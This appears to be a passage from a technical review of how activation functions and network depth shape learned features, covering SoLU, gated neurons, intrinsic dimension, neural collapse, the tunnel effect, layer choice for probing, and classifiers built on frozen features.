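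In a follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird removed the privileged directions altogether. The experiment compared ordinary tanh with a version that depends only on the length of the vector:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

The two functions give the same output for vectors along the neuron axes. For example, both turn (2, 0) into (0.96, 0). They differ on other vectors, such as (2, 2), which ordinary tanh turns into (0.96, 0.96) and the other version turns into (0.70, 0.70). The length of the other version's output depends only on the length of its input.

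Bird trained five autoencoders of each kind on CIFAR, with 18 neurons in the layer under study. With ordinary tanh, the feature vectors gradually collected into narrow beams, mostly along the neuron axes or diagonally between them. The number of vectors close to the planes between axes, counting a vector once for each plane it was near, rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000. With the rotation-symmetric version, the number stayed near 2,000 and the vectors remained spread out. The results were similar for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero. Deeper networks with the symmetric functions formed some clusters, but these generally pointed in directions unrelated to the axes and probably reflected the images themselves.

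Preliminary results also linked the beams to higher reconstruction error, so what makes features easier to read could make them less accurate. However, the evidence for the beams comes from inspecting density plots, which can exaggerate clusters along the axes, rather than from a statistical test. Both sets of experiments used small, fully connected autoencoders. In larger networks, the optimizer, normalization and output layer may each favor different directions, and these results don't show which influence would be strongest.

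### Tanh and ReLU on the same task

Two functions that privilege the same axes can still produce very different features. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer on a simple task. The inputs came from four clusters, A, B, C and D, with random centers. A and B had one label and C and D had the other, so the task did not require the network to tell A from B.

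To simplify the analysis, Alleman and colleagues fixed each neuron's readout weight a at 1 or −1, which made little difference to the results. Each update then changes a hidden neuron's incoming weights w by a multiple of

Δw = Σᵢ εᵢ f′(w · xᵢ) xᵢ, where εᵢ = a(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the correct label of example i, ŷᵢ is the network's output, and f′ is the slope of the activation function. This is ordinary backpropagation. If A and B have label 1, then for a neuron with a = 1, ε is positive for A and B and negative for C and D. If the slope were the same everywhere and the errors were equally large for all clusters, every update would move w in the direction A + B − C − D, and the neuron would come to measure only the label. The slope changes this by determining how much each example contributes to the update.

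Suppose that the cluster centers are perpendicular vectors of equal length, and that the neuron starts with a weighted sum of 1 for A and −1 for B. ReLU has a slope of 1 for A and 0 for B, so only A contributes to the update, which moves the neuron's weights toward A. The neuron's response to A grows while its response to B stays at zero, so it becomes a detector for A. Other neurons start out responding more strongly to B and become detectors for B. Together, these neurons distinguish A from B even though the labels do not.

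The slope of tanh at z is 1 − tanh²(z), which is 0.42 at both 1 and −1, so A and B initially affect the neuron's weights equally. Once the weighted sums for A and B have reached 2 and 0, the slopes are 0.07 and 1. B now affects the weights about 14 times as much as A, and the neuron's response to B catches up with its response to A. Most tanh neurons therefore end up responding similarly to A and B, and their features resemble the labels.

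Alleman and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the hidden features. The original labels were easy to recover from both kinds of network. They also tried groupings that the networks had never learned, such as A and C against B and D. Accuracy on these groupings started high for both, then rose during training in the ReLU networks and fell in the tanh networks. However, a classifier that had learned the original distinction from only some of the clusters worked better on the other clusters when it used tanh features than when it used ReLU features.

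The better activation function for reuse depends on the new task. Tanh features suit a task that needs the same distinction as the original labels, especially if there are few training examples. ReLU features are safer if the new task needs a distinction that the original labels ignored. For example, a tanh network trained to tell animals from vehicles may lose more of the difference between dogs and cats than a ReLU network would.

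The contrast disappears if the task is exclusive-or, where the clusters sit at the corners of a square and opposite corners share a label. A + B − C − D is then zero, so no single input direction points toward the label. Neurons in both kinds of network learned to tell apart clusters with the same label. When Alleman and colleagues moved the clusters so that a straight line could partly separate the labels, tanh networks switched to label-like features after a small change, while ReLU networks changed gradually. Adding more noise to the training inputs delayed the switch in tanh networks.

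Tanh differs from ReLU in two ways that could explain these results. It flattens out for both large positive and large negative inputs, and it is symmetric around zero. To separate the two, Alleman and colleagues capped ReLU at 1, which makes it flat at both ends but still asymmetric around zero. Networks with this function behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU to make it linear around zero had only a modest effect. The flattening at both ends is therefore the main cause.

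The difference also appeared in deeper networks. In networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers, trained on 32 clusters with 5 sets of labels, the features resembled the labels more closely with each layer. In the last layer, the resemblance was stronger with tanh, especially on a harder version of the task. Alleman and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, on the photo collections CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They merged the ten classes into five pairs so that each label again covered two kinds of image. The activation function had the same kind of effect in every case, though its size varied.

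### Similar distances, different neurons

The activation function also affects how many neurons in a layer respond to each class. With 100 neurons and two classes, one network might have a single neuron for each class and 98 silent neurons, while another might have 50 neurons for each class. The distances between feature vectors would be the same in both networks apart from an overall scale, so clustering would find the same groups, but the networks would look very different to a person examining single neurons.

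van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, found differences of this kind between activation functions. They developed a theory for very wide networks and compared it with trained networks, first on artificial data and then on images.

| Activation function | How the neurons represent the classes |
|---|---|
| None (linear) | Every neuron responds to all classes, with different strengths |
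| Sigmoidal | Large groups of neurons share the same combination of classes |
| ReLU | A few neurons each respond to one class, and the rest carry little information about the task |

In their artificial task, the similarities between feature vectors were much the same in all three cases, whereas Alleman and colleagues found that the overall geometry differed between tanh and ReLU. The artificial inputs may explain why the similarities changed so little. They were all at right angles to one another and their classes were assigned at random, so there were no smaller clusters within a class for ReLU to preserve.

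In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on the digits 0, 1 and 2 from MNIST, three neurons each responded to one digit, in both training and new images. ReLU networks with two hidden layers developed class-specific neurons in both layers on the artificial task. The patterns were less reliable on harder images. When van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained a sigmoidal network on 100 CIFAR-10 images, its neurons formed clear groups for those images but not for new ones.

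Their training method was also unusual. It included weight decay that depends on the size of the dataset, and they suspect this is why other researchers had not seen such clear patterns before. They note that rotating the features would hide the patterns.

### Gated neurons

Many language models no longer use ReLU or tanh in their feedforward layers. Llama and OLMo use a function called SwiGLU, while Gemma uses a close relative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, describe what a single SwiGLU neuron adds to the residual stream:

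Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out

where Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron computes two weighted sums of the same input x, one with the gate weights and one with the input weights. It applies Swish to the first and multiplies the result by the second. The product is the neuron's activation, and it determines how much of the output vector w_out the neuron adds. Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can therefore have a large positive or a large negative activation:

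| Gate sum | Input sum | Swish of gate sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |

The neuron axes are still privileged, because each neuron does its multiplication separately. But a positive activation doesn't have a fixed meaning, because flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out reverses the sign of every activation without changing the neuron's effect.

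The tool GLUScope shows text examples for each of the four sign combinations of a neuron's gate and input sums. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and examined a neuron in its last block. The neuron's output vector points toward the word "again", while its gate and input weights both point away from it. The gate sum was positive and the input sum negative for 67.7% of tokens, although they had expected the two sums to usually have the same sign because the two sets of weights are so similar. The strongest examples usually came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

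The clearest pattern appeared when both sums were negative, which happened for 17.34% of tokens. In the strongest of these cases, "again" was often the next word or at least a plausible one, as after "once". The activation is positive in these cases, so the neuron makes "again" more likely. Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern for the other two combinations. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so activations with a negative gate sum are usually small, and a tool that listed only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed the "again" pattern.

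Another approach compares a neuron's weights directly, without running the model on text. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorts gated neurons into six classes by whether their gate, input and output vectors are parallel or perpendicular. "Depletion" neurons, for example, remove the direction of their gate vector from the residual stream. A neuron's class doesn't show what that direction means.

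### An activation function designed to be readable

In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to make neurons easier to read by changing the activation function. Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual function in a transformer's feedforward layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

SoLU multiplies each weighted sum by its softmax value, so a large sum suppresses the smaller ones. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature that occupies one neuron keeps almost all of its strength, while one spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters. Training therefore favors features that line up with individual neurons.

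On its own, SoLU made the models perform like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller. With a normalization step added after it, the models performed about as well as ordinary ones at every size, from 1 layer to 64 layers with about 50 billion weights.

To test readability, three of the researchers judged 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading passages of text that strongly activated it. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category seemed to explain at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. At 64 layers, the difference was smaller, with 33% in the ordinary model and 42% in the SoLU model. Elhage and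 colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognize.

A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so SoLU wasn't responsible for the whole improvement. Normalization rescales the vector after SoLU, which can restore features that SoLU has shrunk. The researchers interpreted activations from before this step, where such features are easy to overlook.

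One researcher examined a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by whether they fit this description. Far more of the weak activations failed to fit after normalization than before. The check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that SoLU made some features easier to read while hiding others in small activations, perhaps because the layer had more features to store than neurons.

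Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure of readability. A neuron's strongest activations can all fit one description while its weaker ones are unrelated to it. An activation function that favors large activations may make the strongest ones fit a single description better without doing the same for the weaker ones.

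## What changes with depth and which layer to use

A network with 24 blocks produces at least 24 feature vectors for each input, and anyone who wants to reuse its features has to pick one. People usually pick the last one because the network's output depends on it directly, and it is often the best for the original task. For new tasks, a vector from an earlier layer frequently works better, because late layers tend to discard details that the original task didn't need.

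### Classes become easier to separate

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe to study the layers between input and output. They trained a separate probe on each layer and found that accuracy rose steadily with depth. They explain this rise as an indirect consequence of requiring the classes to be separable at the last layer. Accuracy also rises in the exclusive-or network, where a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right from the raw inputs but all four from the hidden layer.

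Probe accuracy doesn't show how the feature vectors are arranged. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) looked at where the vectors of ImageNet photographs lie most densely. In ResNet152, a convolutional network with 152 layers, the early layers removed groupings unrelated to the classes, and by layer 34 the vectors formed a single cloud. Two dense regions appeared at layer 97, one for animals and one for objects, and the individual classes emerged only around layer 140. In a vision transformer, the process was more gradual and the dense regions appeared by the middle of the network. In iGPT, an image generator that learned without labels, images of the same class were close neighbors in the middle layers, so the best layer for recognizing classes may depend on what the network learned to do.

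### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of feature vectors is the number of coordinates needed to locate a vector within the set. If the inputs to the exclusive-or network can be any numbers between 0 and 1, the feature vectors form a bent line from (0,0) through (1,0) to (2,1). Each vector has two entries, but the single number x₁ + x₂ determines both, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

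Researchers usually estimate the dimension from distances between neighbors. For each vector, the TwoNN method takes the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbor and the distance r₂ to the second nearest, and computes

d ≈ 1 / average of ln(r₂/r₁)

In d dimensions, the number of neighbors within a distance r of a point grows roughly as r^d, so when d is high, the second-nearest neighbor is barely farther away than the nearest. A typical ratio of the second distance to the first is 2.7 on a line and 1.1 in ten dimensions.

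In many networks, this estimate first rises with depth and then falls. Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, found this pattern in two image classifiers, where each ReLU step multiplied the estimate by about 1.16. *Pre-processing and Compression* (2024) found that the peak is higher for datasets that start with a higher dimension. *Prune and distill* (2022) reports a similar profile in the visual cortex of rats and cites a conjecture that the early rise comes from removing simple information such as brightness and contrast.

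*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) explains how removing information can raise the estimated dimension. When 100 points are scattered over a strip 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide, neighboring points are about 10 units apart along the strip. The width hardly affects the distances between them, so the estimate is close to 1. If a layer shrinks the length to 1 unit, the same points fill a square and the estimate rises to about 2, although the true dimension was already 2. In real images, the long side could correspond to brightness.

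Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, proved that the true dimension cannot rise in most networks. Almost every standard layer has a limit L on how much it can stretch distances, so all the data within a distance r of a point must end up within L·r of that point's new position. If the share of data near the point shrinks as r^d when r gets smaller, the share near its new position cannot shrink any faster, so the dimension there is at most d. Yet their estimates rose in the early layers of three language models, and in an image classifier when they measured each class separately. The estimators therefore cannot be tracking the true dimension, even with a constant error. The measured rise may still reflect a real change in how the vectors are spaced, but it isn't evidence that early layers create new dimensions. The later fall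 is compatible with the theorem, though it comes from the same unreliable estimators.

### Neural collapse

The loss of detail is easiest to see in the last hidden layer of a classifier. Engineers often keep training a classifier after it labels every training example correctly. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that during this phase the feature vectors of each class move closer together until they nearly equal the class average. They called this neural collapse.

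The class averages also move into a regular arrangement. Once the overall average is subtracted, they have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), which gives 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. Ten centered averages span only nine dimensions, however many dimensions the feature vector has. The weights of the final classifier line up with the class averages, so classifying an image amounts to finding the nearest average.

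*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says this structure is often beneficial, and *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the extra training can improve robustness and accuracy on new images. But a fully collapsed vector contains only the class. The exclusive-or network is only partly collapsed. It gives (0,1) and (1,0) the same feature vector but keeps (0,0) and (1,1) apart, although they also share a label. Full collapse would give (0,0) and (1,1) the same vector, and a probe could no longer detect whether both inputs were 1.

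Real networks do not fully reach this state. Collapse is gradual and begins before the training error reaches zero. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that strong collapse on training images may not carry over to test images. In several of its experiments, more collapse on the training data went with worse accuracy on new images and new tasks, so it is risky to treat collapse as a sign of good features.

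### The tunnel effect

Compression can begin long before the last layer. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained image classifiers and put a linear probe on every layer. In each network, the early layers did most of the work of separating the classes. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, added little accuracy. They defined the start of the tunnel as the layer where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy:

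| Network | Layers | Training images | Start of the tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Layer 4 |
| VGG, convolutional | 19 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 7 |
| VGG, convolutional | 19 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Layer 8 |
| ResNet, convolutional | 34 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 20 |
| ResNet, convolutional | 34 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 29 |

The tunnel layers still change the features. In the VGG network, vectors from the same class moved closer together and the class centers moved apart. Masarczyk and colleagues also counted the directions in which the vectors varied noticeably, ignoring any whose variation, as they measured it, was below a thousandth of the largest. In the fully connected and VGG networks, this count fell to about the number of classes by the end of the tunnel.

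To test the effect on new tasks, the researchers trained probes on the layers of CIFAR-10 networks to recognize ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, the best features came from the last layer before the tunnel, and accuracy declined inside it. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, and their accuracy on the new task began to fall at an earlier layer. This makes sense if a network keeps only the distinctions its training task requires, since ten classes require fewer than a hundred.

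Adding layers to the fully connected network lengthened only the tunnel, which still began at layer 4. The tunnel layers' weights changed little during training, but resetting them to their starting values made the network much worse. In the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the tunnel covered only the last few layers. Because the tunnel varied so much between designs, these small classifiers don't provide a general rule for which layer to use.

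### The middle layers of language models

Language models aren't trained on the classes that a later user cares about, so training doesn't require their late layers to preserve those classes. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark for text embeddings: 10 classification tasks, 6 clustering tasks, 4 reranking tasks, 3 tasks of judging whether two texts match, and 9 of comparing the meanings of sentences. The models included the transformers Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, as well as Mamba, which processes text without attention.

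In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had earlier also found an average advantage of at least 2%. The last layer may have lost information that describes the text but doesn't help predict the next token.

Skean and colleagues also looked for properties that could identify a good layer without testing it on a task. They used seven measures. Three describe how widely the vectors spread out, and a fourth describes how sharply the path through successive token vectors turns. The other three test whether two copies of a text, each with random typing errors, still have vectors that are similar to each other and different from those of other texts.

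The measures of spread are based on an entropy:

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the i-th principal direction. If two tokens have identical vectors, one direction accounts for all of it and S is 0. If their vectors are equally long and perpendicular, two directions account for half each and S is 0.69. In Pythia, the entropy S of the tokens within a text dropped sharply in the middle layers, while in BERT it stayed high throughout.

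The best layers in Pythia are near the most compressed ones, although compression hurt transfer in the image classifiers. The two kinds of compression are different. Neural collapse makes different inputs look alike, whereas the entropy in Pythia can fall because the tokens of one text come to share information about the whole text. The average over those tokens could then describe the text well and still differ from the average for another text.

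All seven measures were strongly related to accuracy across the layers of a small Pythia model, especially DiME, one of the measures based on typing errors. But neighboring layers have similar features, so this is weaker evidence than the same relation across many independent models would be.

### The disagreement over vision models

Skean and colleagues then probed five vision transformers on ImageNet. In four of them, including ViT (trained on labels) and DINOv2 (trained without labels on altered copies of images), accuracy rose through the final layers. Only AIM did best in the middle layers. AIM predicts the next patch of an image from the patches before it, much as a language model predicts the next token, and the researchers concluded that this kind of training makes the middle layers best.

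Two other results don't fit that explanation. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision model to match images with their captions, not to predict patches in order. Its best features for tasks such as answering questions about images and detecting objects were in intermediate layers. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained probes on frozen ResNets and vision transformers and found intermediate layers useful when the new images differed from the training images, even in ViT.

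The test data may explain the difference. ImageNet consists of ordinary photographs, much like the ones these models are trained on. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested this with a ViT trained on a larger version of ImageNet. The final layer remained strong on flower photographs and CIFAR-10, but intermediate layers did better than the final one when the researchers altered the contrast of the CIFAR-10 images or added speckle noise. After they fine-tuned the model on each dataset, probe accuracy rose steadily toward the final layers.

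This suggests that both sides were right about their own tests. The last layers are best when the task resembles the network's training, as it did in Alain and Bengio's early experiments. Training a network to predict tokens or patches in order may still favor the middle layers, but they can perform best without it.

### Eight read-out points in every block

Earlier comparisons mostly took one vector from each block. Odonnat and colleagues took eight, following the steps inside a transformer block:

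| Label | What it contains |
|---|---|
| LN1 | The residual stream after the first normalization |
| MHA | The output of attention |
| RC1 | The residual stream after adding that output |
| LN2 | RC1 after the second normalization |
| FC1 | The weighted sums of the feedforward neurons |
| Act | The activations of those neurons |
| FC2 | The output of the feedforward part |
| RC2 | The residual stream after adding that output |

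The researchers averaged the vectors over all image patches or text tokens and trained more than 144,000 logistic regressions on the averages. The vision experiments covered 270 combinations of model and dataset, using 15 models with 22 million to 7 billion weights and 18 datasets. The language experiments used nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion weights, and 24 classification tasks in 31 languages.

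The usual choice, the residual stream after the last block, served as the baseline. They label it RC2@100, for 100% of the depth. If g(ℓ, m) is the gain in accuracy over the baseline from reading point m at depth ℓ, then the three "oracle gains" are

G_layer = max over ℓ of g(ℓ, RC2)

G_module = max over m of g(100, m)

G_joint = max over ℓ and m of g(ℓ, m)

The first value comes from the best depth in the residual stream, the second from the best point within the last block, and the third from the best point in any block. Because the third search includes the other two, its value can never be smaller than theirs.

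In vision models, choosing the point within the block generally helped more than choosing the depth, and choosing both gave gains of up to about 10 percentage points. Feedforward neuron activations were the best point in 64.8% of the combinations, compared with 5.9% for the residual stream. In language models, depth mattered more in all but one case, and choosing both gave gains of up to about 4 points. The best point was LN2 in eight of the nine models, at 50% to 70% of the depth.

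Odonnat and colleagues therefore proposed two fixed choices that need no search: Act@100, the neuron activations in the last block, for vision, and LN2@60, the normalized stream at 60% of the depth, for language. They compared how much of the joint gain each strategy recovers on average:

| Strategy | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at its best depth | 31.9% | 39.3% |
| Fixed choice (Act@100 or LN2@60) | 41.9% | 86.0% |
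| Same point as the fixed choice, at its best depth | 78.1% | 99.8% |

LN2@60 beat the baseline in every language model, by 2.44 points on average. With Qwen3 8B, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 61.1%, while the residual stream at the same depth reached 58.3%. Gemma 3 12B reached 64.2%, close to the 64.4% of EmbeddingGemma, a model built for embeddings. The benefit varied by task, with a gain of 10.9 points on a Polish sentiment task and a loss of 2.2 points on sorting tweets by topic.

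The residual stream at its best depth gained only about 1 point in these models, far less than the 16% at the top of Skean and colleagues' range, although the models and tasks were different. It is also surprising that normalization matters so much, since it only rescales each token's vector. It may help by preventing a few tokens with very large vectors from dominating the average, or by making the classifier easier to fit. The language benchmark's classifier is trained on only 8 to 16 examples per label, and the protocol, unlike the one for vision, doesn't mention putting all features on the same scale first. If normalization helps by making the classifier easier to fit, part of the gain would disappear with a more careful classifier.

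Act@100 is less dependable. It improved on the baseline in 63.7% of the vision combinations. In the smallest ViT, it lowered average accuracy from 61.8% to 55.2%, because the activations in the last block were much worse than those in earlier blocks.

### Why difficult transfers gain more

The gains in vision were largest on the hardest datasets. Odonnat and colleagues measured a dataset's transfer difficulty by the baseline's average error across all 15 models, and this difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the joint gain. For the 307-million-weight DINOv2, the joint gain was 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.4 points on Quickdraw, a collection of simple sketches.

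Late layers discard variation that was of little use in training. If the new images resemble the training images, the discarded details are probably unimportant for them too. But a model trained on photographs might learn to ignore small differences in the shape of a line. Those differences could be essential for recognizing a sketch, and earlier layers would still contain them.

Some of the correlation arises because easier datasets leave less room for improvement. DINOv2's baseline was 99.0% on CIFAR-10, so it could gain at most 1 point, while its baseline on Quickdraw was 59.6%. The gain eliminated 10% of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10, 21% on Quickdraw and only 6% on RxRx1, the hardest dataset, where the baseline was 4.8%. So the relative benefit doesn't rise steadily with difficulty, at least in this model.

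Another experiment provides better evidence for the explanation. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on increasingly corrupted ones. As the corruption got worse, the best layer to probe was earlier in the network, which extra room for improvement cannot explain. Models that saw more data in training also had smaller gains, perhaps because fewer test images were unfamiliar. But those models also differed in design and training methods, so the amount of data may not be the cause.

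### Is it only the greater width?

The Act vector is usually longer than the residual stream. In the 307-million-weight ViT, the Act vector has 4,096 entries and the residual stream has 1,024. A linear classifier can separate examples more easily when it has more independent features, so the comparison with the baseline might favor Act for that reason alone.

To test this, Odonnat and colleagues compared Act with FC1, which has the same length but comes before the activation function. The average accuracies for the last block were:

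| Model (307 million weights) | Baseline | FC1 | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 66.0% | 64.3% | 68.2% |
| DINOv2 | 78.0% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| DINOv3 | 79.8% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| AIMv2 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 80.2% |

FC1 did worse than the baseline in all four models, so a longer vector alone isn't enough to improve on it. But FC1 is a linear function of LN2, which has only 1,024 entries in this ViT, so FC1's 4,096 entries can vary in at most 1,024 independent directions. The activation function removes that limit, so Act may still benefit from more independent directions. Compressing Act to 1,024 entries before training the probe would test this more directly.

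The activation function also changes what information remains after averaging. Suppose a neuron's weighted sums are 3 and −3 in two patches of one image, and 0 and 0 in two patches of another. The average of the sums is 0 for both images. After ReLU, the averages are 1.5 and 0, which shows that the neuron responded to something in the first image. This would give Act an advantage unrelated to its length.

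### Choosing a layer in practice

The oracle gains are upper bounds because they are computed by choosing the read-out point with the highest test score. A model with 24 blocks has 192 read-out points, and the lead of the highest-scoring one is probably partly due to luck. With 2,000 test images and 90% accuracy, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, although much of this error is shared between read-out points and cancels out when they are compared. Luck may also contribute to the finding that some middle layer nearly always beats the last.

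The fixed choices avoid a new search for each task, but Odonnat and colleagues chose them using the same results they then used to evaluate them. For instance, the 60% in LN2@60 is the average of the best depths in their nine models. The figures of 42% and 86% may therefore be somewhat optimistic for other models. Someone with enough labeled examples can set some aside, compare several layers on them and leave the test set for the end. If the new images will differ from the training images, the examples set aside should differ in the same way.

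A more elaborate method combines several layers. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, introduced Layer-wise Optimal Embedding Selection, or LOES, in May 2026. It uses a sample of labeled training examples and proceeds in steps:

1. It fits a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, from each layer's features to the labels. It selects the layer with the best combination of low error and evenly spread features.
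2. For every remaining layer, it removes the part that the selected layers can already predict linearly.
3. It tests how well the rest explains the errors that remain, and gives each layer a score.
4. It adds the layer with the lowest score and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has the desired number of layers.

The score is

Score = Loss + α(1 − Iso) + γ·Red − η·Tri

Loss is the error in step 3. Iso is high when the features vary by similar amounts in every direction, and Red is high when the layer resembles one already selected. Tri is the average area of the triangles between class centers, which is large when the classes are well spread out. The user sets the strengths α, γ and η. Because of the removal in step 2, a mediocre layer with new information can be chosen over a better layer that repeats what the first layer selected contains.

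The later steps of LOES are harder to interpret because, after choosing a layer, it fits that layer to the original labels again and adds the prediction to the previous total. If the correct value is 1 and two layers each predict 0.9, the total is 1.8 and the calculated error is −0.8, much larger in size than the 0.1 left by the first layer alone. The errors used to choose the third and later layers may therefore no longer match the mistakes that the selected layers still make.

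Batra and colleagues report that LOES consistently beat standard baselines across many models and types of data, with larger gains in deeper models. When they applied it to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using a collection of car photographs, it selected middle layers with evenly spread features. The even spread is partly expected, since the score rewards it. LOES chooses among whole layers, so it could miss the differences within blocks that Odonnat and colleagues found later that year.

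## Reusing frozen features in a classifier

After choosing a layer, one can train a new classifier on its features and leave the network unchanged. The network then processes each training example only once, and the new classifier is small enough to train on an ordinary computer.

### The procedure

1. Divide the labeled examples into training, validation and test sets. Related examples, such as several scans of one patient, must stay in the same set.
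2. Run each input through the network once and store its feature vector h.
3. Standardize the vectors. For each entry, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set, and replace h with z = (h − μ)/σ. The validation and test vectors use the same μ and σ.
4. Fit a logistic regression with several strengths of regularization, and keep the version that does best on the validation set.
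5. Measure its accuracy once on the test set.

For K classes, the logistic regression has a weight vector wₖ and a bias bₖ per class, and gives class k the probability

pₖ = exp(wₖ · z + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · z + bⱼ)

Fitting it means minimizing

−(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | zᵢ) + λ Σₖ ‖wₖ‖²

where yᵢ is the correct label of example i and N is the number of training examples. The second term is the regularization, which penalizes large weights with strength λ. A vector of 1,024 numbers and ten classes require 1,024 × 10 weights and 10 biases, or 10,250 trainable parameters.

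Standardization matters because the penalty depends on the scale of the features. In the exclusive-or network, multiplying the second neuron's activation by 10 let its readout weight shrink from −2 to −0.2. The penalty on that weight would fall from 4λ to 0.04λ, even though the output stayed the same. Both versions of the neuron have the same standardized values, so step 3 removes the difference.

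### Nearest neighbors and fine-tuning

Nearest-neighbor classification also uses frozen features, but it has no weights to train. It finds the stored vectors closest to a new one and picks the most common label among them. Adding a class requires only a few stored examples. But with 50,000 stored vectors of 1,024 numbers, each prediction takes about 51 million multiplications, compared with 10,240 for the logistic regression. The method also gives every number in a vector equal weight, so variation unrelated to the task can determine which vectors are closest.

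Fine-tuning runs the network forward and backward on every pass over the data, and the backward run takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources. It keeps each weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W is 1,024 by 1,024 and the thin matrices have a width of 16, training adjusts 32,768 numbers instead of about a million.

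The table gives rough figures for a vision transformer with 24 blocks and 307 million weights, trained on 50,000 images in ten classes. It assumes 30 passes over the data for both kinds of fine-tuning and 4 bytes per stored number.

| Method | Trained parameters | Training cost per image, in forward runs | Storage per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0 | 1 | 205 MB |
| Logistic regression | 10,250 | 1 | 41 KB |
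| LoRA | About 7 million | 60–90 | 28 MB |
| Full fine-tuning | About 307 million | 90 | 1.2 GB |

With so few parameters, logistic regression can work with little labeled data. *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (Kumar, Karhana and colleagues, 2026) trained it to distinguish 200 bird species from about 30 photographs of each. With features from a small version of DINOv2, it identified 87.7% of the test photographs correctly.

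### From early transfer to current encoders

Donahue and colleagues showed in *DeCAF* (2013) that features from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, also worked for other visual tasks. Razavian and colleagues tested such features on a wide range of tasks in *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) and found that a linear classifier using them competed well with specialized systems.

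In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, published the same year, Yosinski and colleagues investigated which layers transfer. They trained a network on half of the ImageNet classes, copied and froze its first few layers, and trained new layers on top of them for the other half. The earliest layers transferred with almost no loss of accuracy. Freezing more layers lowered accuracy, partly because later features were specialized for the original classes and partly because neighboring layers had adapted to each other. Fine-tuning the copied layers recovered the lost accuracy and gave better results than training from scratch.

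Kornblith and colleagues compared 16 image classifiers on 12 datasets in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2019). ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with accuracy on the new tasks, at 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 with fine-tuning. However, some training techniques that improved ImageNet accuracy made the frozen features worse for the new tasks. This fits the later finding that a classifier's last layers can discard details irrelevant to the task it was trained on.

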